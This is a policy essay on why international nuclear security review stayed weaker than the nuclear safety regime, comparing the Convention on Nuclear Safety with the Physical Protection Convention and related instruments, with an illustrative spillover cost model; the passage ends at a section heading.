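# Why international nuclear security stayed weaker than the nuclear safety regime

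## What nuclear safety and nuclear security are, and why they are compared

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear material or facilities. Both apply to the same reactors, fuel plants, storage sites and shipments, and involve largely the same companies and ministries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna works on both.

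Governments have built quite different international arrangements for nuclear safety and nuclear security. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, they negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), a 1994 treaty. Each party reports on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants, and every few years the parties meet to question each other about the reports. Security also has a treaty, the 1979 Physical Protection Convention (CPPNM), but its parties do not regularly submit national reports and question each other about them.

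The comparison reached heads of government in 2012, when South Korea hosted the second of four Nuclear Security Summits, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan. According to Dover and Pomper's *Nuclear Security, Post-Fukushima*, many Korean experts argued that their public worried more about safety, while the Obama administration wanted the meeting to stay on security. The two governments reached an uneasy compromise to cover security and the areas where it overlaps with safety. That left room to ask what decades of work on safety standards could teach advocates of stronger security rules.

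### Accident and malice

Nuclear safety and nuclear security differ in the causes of harm they cover. The IAEA's (2022) glossary for people who draft nuclear standards ties security to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" and safety to harm from radiation, "whatever the cause". Read literally, these definitions make safety the broader concept wherever radiation escapes, because it also covers releases caused by sabotage. The agency acknowledges in the same entries that there is no exact distinction between the terms, and it lists areas where the arrangements for each overlap, including access controls, plant engineering and emergency plans.

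Nuclear safety and nuclear security overlap because an accident and an attack can both cut off a reactor's cooling. When operators shut a reactor down, the chain reaction stops almost at once, but radioactive products in the fuel go on decaying and give off heat, at first several per cent of the plant's full power. In most plants, pumps carry this heat away, using electricity from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators on the site. If both stay out for long enough, the water boils off, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material can escape. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the outside supply and disabled the diesel generators, and three of the six reactors partly melted. Saboteurs who felled the power lines and blew up the generators would set off the same sequence. In either case, people downwind would need to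 evacuate and the plant's staff would need spare pumps.

Accidents and sabotage differ in how the first failure comes about. Engineers protect a plant against accidents with several independent layers of equipment, because the layers are very unlikely to all fail at once. An attacker can make them fail together, and can choose a time when a generator is out of service for maintenance. Failure probabilities, which work well for safety engineering, are therefore of little use against sabotage.

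Theft has no counterpart among accidents. The worst case is the theft of weapons-usable material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. The isotope uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel and becomes usable once a reprocessing plant has chemically separated it. The IAEA's top protection category starts at two kilograms of plutonium, which as metal would fit in a coffee cup, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Used fuel is harder to steal because its radiation can give a thief a fatal dose within hours, and the IAEA allows states to place it in a lower category while it stays that dangerous.

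Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so the main security worry at an ordinary power plant is sabotage. Theft matters most at some research reactors, reprocessing plants and storage sites. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), which security specialists would like to copy, covers only land-based civil power plants, so it excludes many of the sites that worry them most.

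### Physical protection and the secret yardstick

Physical protection, the core of nuclear security and the older legal term, covers the guards, barriers, detection and response that protect material and sites. A sensor registers an intruder, and someone checks whether the alarm is real; the IAEA counts detection as complete only after that check. Fences, walls and locked doors then slow the intruder down. The system works if guards or police arrive in sufficient strength before the intruder gets through. An employee with a valid pass can already get past some of these barriers, so sites also vet staff, keep exact accounts of material and require two people to be present for sensitive work.

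Some specialists use "physical protection" to mean only guards and fences, not computer security. The older texts encourage this usage. Sarah Case Lackner of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation examined the current edition of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's detailed recommendations on physical protection. Her *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025) reports that the document never uses the term "computer security" and mentions cyber attack in two places.

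A state decides how strong the guards at a nuclear site must be by setting a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that the operator must be able to defeat. It typically covers their number, weapons and tools, and whether an insider helps them. Police and intelligence services supply much of the information. The state's own forces deal with any greater threat.

States normally keep the details of their design basis threat secret because attackers could plan around them. A group that knew a site was prepared for six attackers with rifles could send ten, or bring explosives. Safety regulators can publish the size of the earthquake that a plant must withstand, because doing so does not make earthquakes stronger. States have the same reason to keep guard numbers, response times and exercise results secret. But a foreign government needs to know both a site's protection and the threat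 it has to meet to judge whether the protection is good enough, and the host has grounds to withhold both. A host could still disclose that it has a design basis threat, when it last revised it, and whether its regulator tests the guards. How far such general facts can reassure anyone is disputed.

### Who does what

The operator, the company or public body that holds the licence and runs the site, has primary responsibility for running the plant safely and, usually, for protecting it up to the level of the design basis threat. The national regulator licenses the operator, inspects the site and can impose penalties. Other arms of the state help with security, because no plant's own staff can handle every conceivable attack. In France, for example, an authority independent of the government supervises safety, while a ministry supervises security, partly because the security regulator must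 also judge how police and other state forces would respond.

The IAEA stands outside this chain of command. It publishes standards and guidance, trains people and sends experts to states that invite them, but it cannot give operators orders on safety or security. Article III of its founding Statute authorises it to establish safety standards, according to the front matter of *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by INSAG, the agency's safety advisory group. The Statute contains no specific reference to physical protection or security, according to *Nuclear Security Primer* (2015), a survey of the existing rules by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington. Successive Directors General interpreted the provisions on health and safety as covering security, and member states came to accept this. By 2015 members were arguing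 less about the mandate than about sovereignty and priorities, and donations paid for most of the security work. In a 2026 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Sitara Noor wrote that voluntary funding reflects low priority and makes the work uncertain.

IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites under safeguards agreements to verify that the state itself is not diverting material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must submit all their nuclear material to this system. The inspectors count and measure the material, but they do not check the guards, and protecting the material from theft is the state's responsibility. Governments that resist outside review of their security therefore already admit inspectors to the same buildings for another purpose, which suggests that sovereignty alone does not explain their resistance.

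Peer review is the examination of one state's or operator's practice by experts from others. Operators of nuclear power plants review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl. The IAEA organises reviews on request. Its OSART missions examine a plant's operational safety, IRRS missions a country's safety regulator, and IPPAS missions a country's physical protection. Governments review one another at the meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). Security therefore has peer review, but not one held at fixed intervals in which every party to a treaty takes part and answers to the others.

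### The question

States are responsible for both nuclear safety and nuclear security. The parties to the CNS affirm this for safety in its preamble, and the parties to the security treaty made it the first of their principles of physical protection. Neither treaty allows an international official to close a plant. The question is why governments that kept control of both fields agreed to regular mutual review of safety but not of security.

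Nuclear security has a treaty that is binding on its parties, the Physical Protection Convention, and the common claim that it has none exaggerates the contrast with safety. The convention began chiefly as a treaty about material in international transport, and its 2005 Amendment extended it to domestic use, storage and transport and to facilities. Older writing misleads on this point because the amendment did not enter into force until 2016. Dover and Pomper counted 51 of the 97 ratifications needed in 2012, and NTI counted 84 of 102 in 2015, the target having risen as more states joined the convention. The parties held a review conference on the original convention in 1992 and another in 2022, after the amendment took effect. NTI made a more exact criticism in 2015, that the treaty provided no means of monitoring how states carry it out and no external review.

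The second overstatement is that international safety standards are binding. The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in projects they carry out with its assistance. Otherwise a state may adopt, adapt or ignore them, unless its own law or another agreement requires them. The security recommendations in INFCIRC/225 are not binding in themselves either, but Lackner reports that many governments treat them as authoritative and that some national regulations and many bilateral agreements refer to them, while a good number of regulators follow their spirit rather than their wording. A country that buys reactor fuel under such an agreement may therefore have a firmer duty to follow the security recommendations than the safety standards. The detailed rules in the two fields have similar legal force, but the fields differ in review and disclosure.

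Three explanations for this recur:

- **Sovereignty.** Governments treat the guarding of dangerous material as part of national defence and policing, and will not let outsiders judge it.
- **Secrecy.** The details that would let other states judge a site's protection would also help someone to defeat it.
- **No accident felt across borders.** Chernobyl spread radioactivity over Europe and made other countries' reactors everybody's business, and no theft or attack has yet done the same for security.

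The rival explanations are more mundane. Many developing countries rank other nuclear goals higher than security, and the IAEA's security work has depended on donations. Successful security also produces no visible results, which the Lowy Institute commentary argues makes political attention hard to sustain.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the available evidence tests some better than others. Theory can show what governments would have reason to do, but not what actually moved them. Treaty texts establish what states owe each other, though a state may do more or less than its treaty requires. Negotiating records are better evidence of motive because they contain refusals and the reasons delegates gave for them, though a delegate who cites secrecy may be protecting a budget or hiding a weakness in security. The practice of review is the most direct evidence on secrecy.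 If states already let foreign experts examine their guards and publish part of the findings, secrecy limits what a review can cover but does not rule it out.

The aftermath of accidents, thefts and attacks can show whether shocks change rules, but the cases are few and other things changed in the same years, including the end of the Cold War. Other fields with secrets to protect provide another test. If states accepted binding inspection in even one of them, secrecy and sovereignty alone cannot be enough to prevent it, although nuclear security might still have obstacles of its own. Comparison with artificial intelligence laboratories, where people now debate international oversight of security, calls for similar caution, because these laboratories mainly have to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can steal by copying a file.

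## What the two sets of treaties require

The comparison mainly concerns two treaties, the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) and the Physical Protection Convention with its 2005 Amendment. Other safety instruments include a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, a 1986 convention on early notification of accidents and, inside the European Union, directives that a court can enforce. Other security instruments include a 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism and Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in 2004.

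| | Safety: the CNS | Security: the Physical Protection Convention with the 2005 Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Land-based civil nuclear power plants, with the fuel and waste stores on their sites | Civil nuclear material in use, storage and transport, and civil facilities where damage could release significant radiation |
| Binding duties | National law, licensing, inspection, a separate regulator; "appropriate steps" towards goals for siting, design and operation | National law, a competent authority, "appropriate" protection; twelve principles to apply as far as "reasonable and practicable"; punishment of theft and sabotage |
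| Technical standard | None binding; the preamble mentions international guidelines | Fixed protection levels for international transport only; the preamble mentions international recommendations |
| Reporting | A report on every obligation before each review meeting | Information on laws and regulations; notice to states concerned after a theft or sabotage |
| Review | Meetings at most three years apart, where each party can question the others' reports | One conference on the treaty as a whole; later ones only if a majority wants them, at least five years apart |

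The security treaty compares quite well with the CNS in scope and duties. It covers research reactors and reprocessing plants, which the CNS leaves out, and it places similar duties on governments to pass laws and set up a regulator. The large differences are in reporting and review.

### Who has joined

The security treaty also has more members. The CNS had 98 parties in April 2026, 97 states and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) of the tenth review meeting. The Physical Protection Convention had 165 parties in 2025, and 138 of them had also joined the Amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025). The other 27 had accepted only the 1979 text, with its narrower duties. The Dutch government's register of parties, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, still listed 138 in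 May 2026. NTI, on a page that it stopped updating in April 2026, lists 163 states plus Euratom for the original convention, one fewer than the IAEA.

Of the other treaties, the one on spent fuel and waste has roughly 90 parties, the one on early notification roughly 130, and the one on nuclear terrorism at least 120. Resolution 1540 binds all 193 members of the United Nations.

Every country with operating power reactors belongs to both of the main treaties, the CNS and the Amendment, except Iran, which has a reactor at Bushehr and belongs to neither. Weak membership therefore explains little of the gap between safety and security.

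### The safety treaty: loose goals and exact procedure

The CNS sets firm duties on how governments regulate nuclear plants but loose ones on engineering. Its text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), requires each party to have a legal framework with licensing, inspection and the power to suspend or revoke licences, and to ban unlicensed operation. The regulator must be effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Articles 9 to 19, which cover matters such as staffing, design and emergency plans, usually require "the appropriate steps" towards a goal. Article 18, for example, calls for "several reliable levels and methods of protection" against a radioactive release, but does not specify how many levels or what frequency of accidents is acceptable. In the preamble, the parties commit themselves to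 fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, and call the treaty an "incentive Convention".

The most demanding engineering clause is Article 6, which covers plants that already existed when a state joined. The state must review their safety and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to the necessary safety level, it should plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible. It may consider its energy supply, economy and environment in timing the shutdown, which leaves it considerable room to keep an old reactor running.

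The drafters were much more exact about procedure. Article 5 requires each party to report, before every review meeting, on what it has done to implement each obligation. Article 20 entitles every party to discuss the others' reports and seek clarification, Article 21 limits the interval between meetings to three years, and Article 24 requires parties to attend.

For the tenth review meeting, the parties had to submit their national reports by 1 September 2025, written questions on each other's reports by 15 December, and answers by 16 March 2026. They met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April. Seven country groups, each including states with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants, spent five days on the reports. Each state gave a short presentation, dealt with the written questions and then took more from the floor. Parties outside a group could join the discussion of a country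 if they had sent questions about it. Each group also had officers from countries outside it. One of them, the rapporteur, drafted a review of every member country in advance for the group to finalise.

Under the safety regime, the parties sent 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. The groups recorded 164 "challenges", which are difficulties a state is expected to work on, and 57 suggestions. The parties report at a later meeting on what they did about these challenges and suggestions. The security regime lacks this process of questions and follow-up.

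The CNS also allows some secrecy. Article 27 preserves each party's right to protect information under its own law, including personal data, commercial secrets, and information on national security or physical protection. Debates at the review meetings are confidential. National reports are also confidential at first, but since the seventh meeting, in 2017, the IAEA has published each one within 90 days of the meeting unless the state concerned objects. Twelve parties had put theirs on the agency's website by the tenth meeting.

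Diplomats drafting a reporting duty for security could therefore copy the safety treaty's exemption for secrets. It is harder to know how much would be left to report, because much of a security regulator's work falls under that exemption, while a safety regulator can write a long report without touching exempt subjects.

### Where safety is weak

The CNS has no sanctions. For the tenth meeting, thirteen parties sent no report, eleven sent theirs late, 33 submitted no written questions, and eleven did not attend. None of the thirteen operates a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than their number suggests. But China, which is building more reactors than any other country, sent its report late. The parties responded by encouraging full participation and asking the secretariat for more training before the next meeting, in 2029.

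The reviews also limit criticism because each country group adopts its findings by consensus and includes the state under review. The group can record a disagreement, but it cannot adopt a blunt conclusion without that state's consent.

The parties also disagreed over who could report on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy. One party told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The UK government rejected Russia's attempt to report on Zaporizhzhia and argued that only Ukraine was entitled to do so (*UK statement to the 10th review meeting*, 2026). For such disagreements, Article 29 provides only for consultation within a meeting of the parties, not for arbitration or a court.

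The IAEA's safety standards remain advisory under the treaty. In the preamble, the parties recognise that international guidelines exist and "can provide guidance". After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending Article 18, on design and construction, but in 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. They agreed that national rules "are to take into account the relevant IAEA Safety Standards". The declaration does not amend the treaty, and its principles are meant to guide the parties "as appropriate".

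### Waste, early warning and the European directives

The Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, adopted in 1997, extends the same method beyond power plants. Its parties also write national reports, exchange questions and meet at least every three years. The reports must list the country's spent fuel and waste facilities and include an inventory of what they hold. Such a list would be of some interest to a thief or saboteur, but the parties decided that other states needed to know broadly what was stored and where. The treaty again lets a state withhold information on physical protection.

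The convention covers spent fuel held for reprocessing at a reprocessing plant only if the state declares reprocessing to be part of its spent fuel management. No safety treaty therefore fully covers these plants, which separate plutonium.

The early notification convention of 1986 has a narrower purpose. It applies when an accident causes, or may cause, a radioactive release that crosses a border and could affect people's safety in another state. The state where it happens must notify the affected countries and the IAEA "forthwith" of the accident's nature, time and exact location, and then supply the information they need to limit the harm. The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those in warships. Governments adopted it within months of Chernobyl, after they had been left uninformed about an accident elsewhere. But it does not show in advance whether a reactor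 is safe.

The European Union is the only place with regional nuclear safety law that binds governments and that a court can enforce. A 2009 directive, strengthened in 2014, covers power plants, research reactors, and enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. New installations must meet the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding early or large releases of radioactivity. The same objective guides reasonably practicable improvements to older installations. In 2015, countries worldwide could agree to similar wording only as a declaration.

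Review is compulsory under the directive as well. At least every ten years, a member state must assess its legal framework and regulator and invite an international peer review. At least every six years, member states must assess their installations on a common topic, invite the others to examine the results and publish the relevant reports. The first topic, in 2017, was the ageing of plants, followed by fire protection. A second directive, adopted in 2011, requires each state to draw up a national programme for spent fuel and waste and to notify it to the European Commission.

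The Commission can take a government that fails in these duties to the Court of Justice. It did so over the waste directive, and in 2019 the court found against Italy for failing to notify the Commission of its programme. The court can fine a government that continues to defy a judgment. But the directives leave most technical detail to national regulators, so they are closer to compulsory review than to a common rulebook. The EU has no equivalent directive on the physical protection of nuclear sites, although Euratom has joined the Physical Protection Convention.

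### The Physical Protection Convention, article by article

The treaty of 1979 was mostly about shipments. Under Articles 3 and 4, parties must protect civil nuclear material during international transport at levels set out in an annex, and may not export or import it without assurances that it will be protected at those levels. The annex levels are the only fixed standards in the treaty. For the most sensitive material, they require storage during transport to be in a protected area open only to people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked, with guards in close communication with a response force.

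In July 2005, the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment that extends Article 2 to domestic material and facilities but keeps Articles 3 and 4 for international transport alone (IAEA, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2006). The treaty therefore sets a minimum level of protection for a kilogram of plutonium while it is travelling between countries, but not once it reaches a domestic store. In her foreword to *Global Nuclear Security* (Podvig, 2011), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the institute's director, Theresa Hitchens, wrote that the conventions did not require states to meet minimum protection standards. Her statement was slightly too broad for transport, but it remains true of domestic sites after the Amendment.

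The new Article 2A took the place of such standards. Each party "shall" maintain an appropriate system of physical protection to prevent theft, recover missing material, protect against sabotage and limit its radiological effects. It must have a legal framework and a competent authority. It must also apply twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". These include the responsibility of licence holders, security culture, defence in depth, contingency plans, and a requirement that protection reflect the state's own current evaluation of the threat.

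Several of these principles closely resemble provisions of the CNS. Both texts give prime responsibility to the licence holder and call for the regulator to be independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy. On quality assurance, both refer to "providing confidence that specified requirements for all activities important to" nuclear safety or physical protection are satisfied. The drafters of the security principles either used the safety text or worked from a common source. The Amendment has no equivalent of Articles 5, 20 and 21 of the CNS, which cover reports and regular meetings to review them. Governments had refused stronger clauses during the negotiations.

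The security principles also use weaker verbs, mostly setting out what a party "should" do where the CNS sets out what it "shall" do. The difference may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests, because the duty to take "appropriate steps" is also open to interpretation, and the CNS also contains the words "reasonably practicable". When Belgium ratified the Amendment in 2013, its government declared that it read the principles as guidelines that "do not, in themselves, constitute legal obligations". The text, however, does require states to apply them as far as is reasonable. A state can also exempt material from the protection system if it reasonably decides that the threat and the material's nature and quantity do not justify it. It should then protect the material "in accordance with prudent management practice".

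The parties stressed sovereignty more heavily in the security treaty. In the preamble to the CNS, responsibility for safety "rests with" the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. The operative text of the amended security treaty says twice that responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely with that State", and the IAEA still used the phrase in a 2025 document on its security work. When Pakistan joined the Amendment in 2016, it declared that the convention gives states and international organisations no basis for actions that impinge on Pakistan's sovereign rights and are not specified in the convention. The wording shows how much governments cared about sovereignty, but neither it nor the safety preamble in itself prevented them from agreeing to report.

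Under Article 5, a state that suffers a theft must take appropriate steps to inform, as soon as possible, the states that appear to it to be concerned. After sabotage, it must inform those that "in its view" are likely to be radiologically affected. Parties "shall" consult, as appropriate, on how to design protection for international transport, but only "may" consult on protection for domestic sites. Under Article 6, a state need not provide anything that its national law forbids it to communicate or that would jeopardise its security or its physical protection. This exemption dates from the original treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) briefing book. In 2005 the parties extended it to information on protecting facilities and barred states from passing confidential information to third parties without the provider's consent.

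Article 14 is the treaty's closest equivalent to a regular report. Each party must inform the IAEA's Director General, the treaty's depositary, of the laws and regulations that give effect to the convention, and the Director General passes the information on to all parties. Even if every party complied, other governments would learn only which rules exist. Unlike a national report under the CNS, the submission need not describe how the regulator applies those rules, what it has found lacking or what it has changed since the last submission. The article does not provide for other states to ask questions about the information.

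Article 16 required the Director General to convene a conference five years after the Amendment entered into force, to review the convention's implementation and its adequacy "in the light of the then prevailing situation". The parties held it in 2022. A majority of parties may then ask for further conferences "at intervals of not less than five years". The next is due in April 2027.

The CNS allows at most three years between review meetings, while the security treaty sets a minimum of five years between review conferences. The CNS parties have held nine review meetings since 1999, including one in 2023 that combined two cycles because of the pandemic. The parties to the security treaty have held two review conferences since it entered into force in 1987. Those conferences also differ in purpose from the CNS meetings. Under Article 16, the parties review how the security treaty as a whole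 is working, and the article does not require any country to submit its own arrangements for examination.

The security treaty is stronger than the CNS in two respects. First, it is also a criminal law treaty with strict rules on offenders. Parties must make theft of nuclear material, sabotage and related threats punishable, and either extradite a suspect or submit the case for prosecution. A government cannot refuse extradition merely because it regards the offence as political. Second, Article 17 allows a party to take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, whereas the CNS offers only consultation. States may opt out of this procedure, and Israel, Pakistan and Singapore are among those that have done so. The procedure is also of limited use for security, since a government would need to know that a neighbour's guarding was poor before it could complain.

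### The terrorism convention and Resolution 1540

The nuclear terrorism convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, is mainly about punishment. It criminalises possessing radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill, injure or cause serious damage. Unlike the Physical Protection Convention, it covers radioactive sources such as those in hospitals. To help prevent such offences, Article 8 requires parties to "make every effort" to adopt appropriate measures to protect radioactive material. They must take the IAEA's recommendations into account but are not required to follow them. The convention has no system of national reports and no review conferences.

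Resolution 1540 has more legal force. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member state without ratification. Each state must adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. It must also account for and secure related materials, and maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures". The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", but it created a committee and called on states to report to it on what they had done.

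Taken literally, the resolution undermines any claim that states have never accepted a general duty to protect nuclear material and report on it to an international body. But the Council imposed the duty on most of them, and for reporting it used "call upon", which is weaker than the "decides" it used for the controls. The committee collects information and helps match states that need assistance with states that offer it. It does not inspect, and any penalty would need a further Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

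### Military material

Article 2(5) of the amended Physical Protection Convention excludes nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility that contains it. The treaty still covers civil material stored at a mixed site, but not the site. In the preamble, the parties recognise that the state possessing military material is responsible for protecting it. They also state their understanding that this material receives, and will continue to receive, "stringent physical protection", but the treaty provides no way to verify this.

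The treaty excludes most of the world's weapons-usable material. Podvig put the world stock in about 2010 at almost 1,475 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 485 tonnes of separated plutonium. Russia and the United States together held about 93 per cent of the uranium. Nuclear-weapon states held some 98 per cent of all the material, but that figure includes civil stocks that the treaty covers, among them about 140 tonnes of plutonium in France and the United Kingdom.

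A better measure of the exclusion is a 2015 Nuclear Threat Initiative estimate that 83 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material was outside civilian programmes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent analysts that includes Podvig, estimated that the world had roughly 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 tonnes of plutonium in 2024. By then Russia and the United States had turned large amounts of military uranium into reactor fuel, while civil plutonium had kept accumulating. The non-civilian share has probably fallen a little since 2015 but is probably still above three-quarters. That share includes fuel for naval reactors and material that governments have declared surplus to their weapons programmes but have not yet eliminated. Whether the surplus still counts as "retained for military purposes" depends largely on how its owner classifies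 it.

The CNS also excludes military activities, since it covers only civil power plants. The exclusion matters more for security, because most of the material that a thief could make into a bomb is in military hands. Even a security treaty with reporting and review as thorough as the CNS's would not cover most of that material if it kept the exclusion in Article 2(5).

Other instruments cover some military material. Resolution 1540 makes no exception for military stocks, so states already have a general duty to secure them. The Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste does not apply to military programmes by default, but a state can declare their spent fuel or waste to be covered. The state alone then decides what information about it to release. The Physical Protection Convention does not offer this option.

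## Arguments from theory: sovereignty, secrecy and harm across borders

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) must explain their safety arrangements to each other at least every three years, while the Physical Protection Convention requires them to share little more than a copy of their laws. Governments usually accept a duty to explain themselves because of spillover, the harm that one state's failure causes in other states. A government that bears only part of the harm is likely to spend too little on preventing it, which gives other governments a reason to press for more. This reasoning underlies the claim that Chernobyl led states to adopt a stronger treaty for safety than for security.

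### A model of spillover

Suppose a measure at a nuclear site costs a state c a year and cuts the yearly probability of a failure by d. A failure would do total harm H, a share s of it abroad. The measure prevents an average of dH in harm a year, of which d(1 − s)H would have fallen at home. A government that considers only its own country takes the measure if d(1 − s)H exceeds c, but the measure is worth taking for all countries together if dH exceeds c.

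If c lies between the two amounts, the measure is worth its cost overall, but the state will not take it alone. Other governments would gain from a treaty that required the state to take it. The gap between the two amounts, dsH, widens as the share of harm abroad rises. The model therefore predicts stronger international rules where more of the harm falls abroad.

The figures in this table are invented. They are the same for both failures except for the share of harm abroad.

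| | Accident at a power plant | Theft of weapons-usable material |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the measure, c | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cut in yearly probability, d | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total harm from a failure, H | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Share of harm abroad, s | 30% | 90% |
| Yearly benefit to all countries, dH | $50 million | $50 million |
| Yearly benefit at home, d(1 − s)H | $35 million | $5 million |
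| Does the state act alone? | Yes | No |
| Is the measure worth its cost to all countries? | Yes | Yes |

The 90 per cent is a guess, but a high share is plausible because thieves can carry a few kilograms of plutonium out of the country and choose any city as the target. A reactor accident usually does most of its damage near the plant, where people lose their homes and the country loses a power station. In a small country with a plant close to its border, though, well over 30 per cent of the damage could fall abroad.

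In this example, the government takes the measure against an accident to protect its own people but neglects the measure against theft. A treaty would be useful for accident measures costing between $35 million and $50 million a year, and for theft measures costing between $5 million and $50 million, a range three times as wide. The plain model therefore predicts a stronger treaty on security than on safety, the reverse of what governments negotiated. It also wrongly predicts that governments would place sabotage under the same reporting and review as accidents, since wind carries radioactivity equally far whether a pump failed or someone blew it up.

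The model also gives a reason for review itself. Suppose two states each have the theft figures, and the harm abroad from material stolen in one always falls on the other. If both pay for the measure, each spends $30 million, prevents $5 million of harm at home and avoids $45 million of harm because of the other's measure, which leaves it $20 million better off. A state that does nothing while the other pays is $45 million better off. Both gain from the agreement, but each would gain more by quietly breaking it. The agreement will last only if each can see whether the other keeps it, which is difficult in security.

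### Who pays when the harm falls elsewhere

A government could dispute that s is high. Thieves may use stolen material in the country they took it from, because carrying it across borders adds to the risk of arrest or because their grievance is against their own government. A state that expects to be the target will see most of the harm as domestic and protect its material well without a treaty. A state that thinks any bomb would go off in New York or Moscow has little reason of its own to spend money on protection.

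The likely target, however, could pay for the other state's guards. In the theft example it would gain $45 million a year from a measure that costs $30 million, so it would still benefit overall. *Nuclear Insecurity as a Commodity* (Gariazzo, 2017), a paper from Texas A&M University, models two states that can each spend money on securing nuclear material and on intercepting it at the border. In cases resembling the American programme to improve security at Russian nuclear sites, some results showed that a state could profit from using its poor security in bargaining, because the other state would pay to improve it. The model uses plausible rather than measured inputs, so it shows that such an incentive can exist, not that Russia acted on it.

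Governments did spend heavily on security in other countries. In 2002, the Group of Eight industrial powers pledged $20 billion over ten years to their Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction, and the United States promised half. According to Luongo's *Nuclear Security Governance for the 21st Century* (2012), most of the non-American money paid for nuclear safety, dismantling submarines and destroying chemical weapons rather than guarding nuclear material. Still, the spending suggests that the risk of harm across borders did move governments to act on security, and that it led to payments from the most worried state rather than mutual duties for all.

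Payments could also have reduced the demand for a treaty. A threatened government can pay for better locks at the sites abroad that worry it most. It can also put detectors at its own border, though highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and smugglers can shield it. A government has fewer ways to protect itself from a neighbour's unsafe reactor without the neighbour's cooperation, because border posts cannot stop a radioactive cloud.

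### Harm that people have seen and traced

Defenders of the spillover argument commonly revise it to say that governments respond to harm that people have seen and traced to its source, rather than to expected harm. Chernobyl met both conditions, because instruments in other countries measured the radioactivity and within days the world knew which reactor had released it.

Theft of nuclear material has been much harder to detect. Luongo reports 18 cases of theft or loss of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and says no facility had reported any of the recovered uranium missing. Police who intercepted material could therefore often prove a loss that no site had noticed. In *Beyond Crises*, Matthew Bunn classed three of these cases as accidental losses and 15 as deliberate theft and smuggling, five of them involving less than a gram. The IAEA stopped publishing updates to its list after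 2008. None of these cases caused harm abroad comparable to that of an accident.

To include tracing in the model, suppose a state expects to answer for a fraction q of the harm abroad, through compensation, sanctions or lost trade. It then acts alone if d(1 − s + qs)H exceeds c. With the theft figures, the left side is $5 million when q is zero and passes $30 million when q reaches about 56 per cent. A state that expected investigators to trace stolen material back to it and a serious penalty to follow would guard the material better even without a treaty.

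Some American specialists proposed raising q on purpose. In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Decker (2011) examined how reliably investigators could attribute nuclear material, how to measure a state's degree of guilt and how other states should respond. Graham Allison wrote in the foreword, "Terrorists have no return address. But states do." But an accused government can deny the finding, and one that fears punishment has a reason to conceal a theft instead of giving a warning that might help recover the material.

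The revised argument combines two claims. The first is that governments underestimate dangers they have not experienced. If so, exercises, intelligence briefings and a frank account of past thefts should strengthen support for review without any disaster. The second is that governments understand the danger well enough but do not expect to be held to account for it. If so, briefings will change little and better tracing will change more. Evidence that officials still opposed review after being convinced of the danger would count against the first claim.

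Both versions are easy to abuse, because one can explain almost any weak regime after the fact by saying the harm was not visible enough. A fair test must define visible harm in advance. If that means damage in a second country that officials publicly trace to a named site, thefts that police intercept should lead to small changes. Sabotage that spread radioactivity over a neighbouring country should lead, within a few years, to a duty to report on security. A strong review system that followed an unsolved theft, or no theft at all, would contradict the explanation.

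The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, shows that harm need not cross a border to change behaviour. Bunn's *Incentives for Nuclear Security* (2005) credits it and Chernobyl with persuading nuclear companies to inspect each other. Three Mile Island released very little radioactivity, but it frightened the American public, and every company with a reactor had reason to fear the next accident at another company's plant. That helps explain why the industry acted, but not why governments signed a treaty, which they did only after Chernobyl.

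### What secrecy covers

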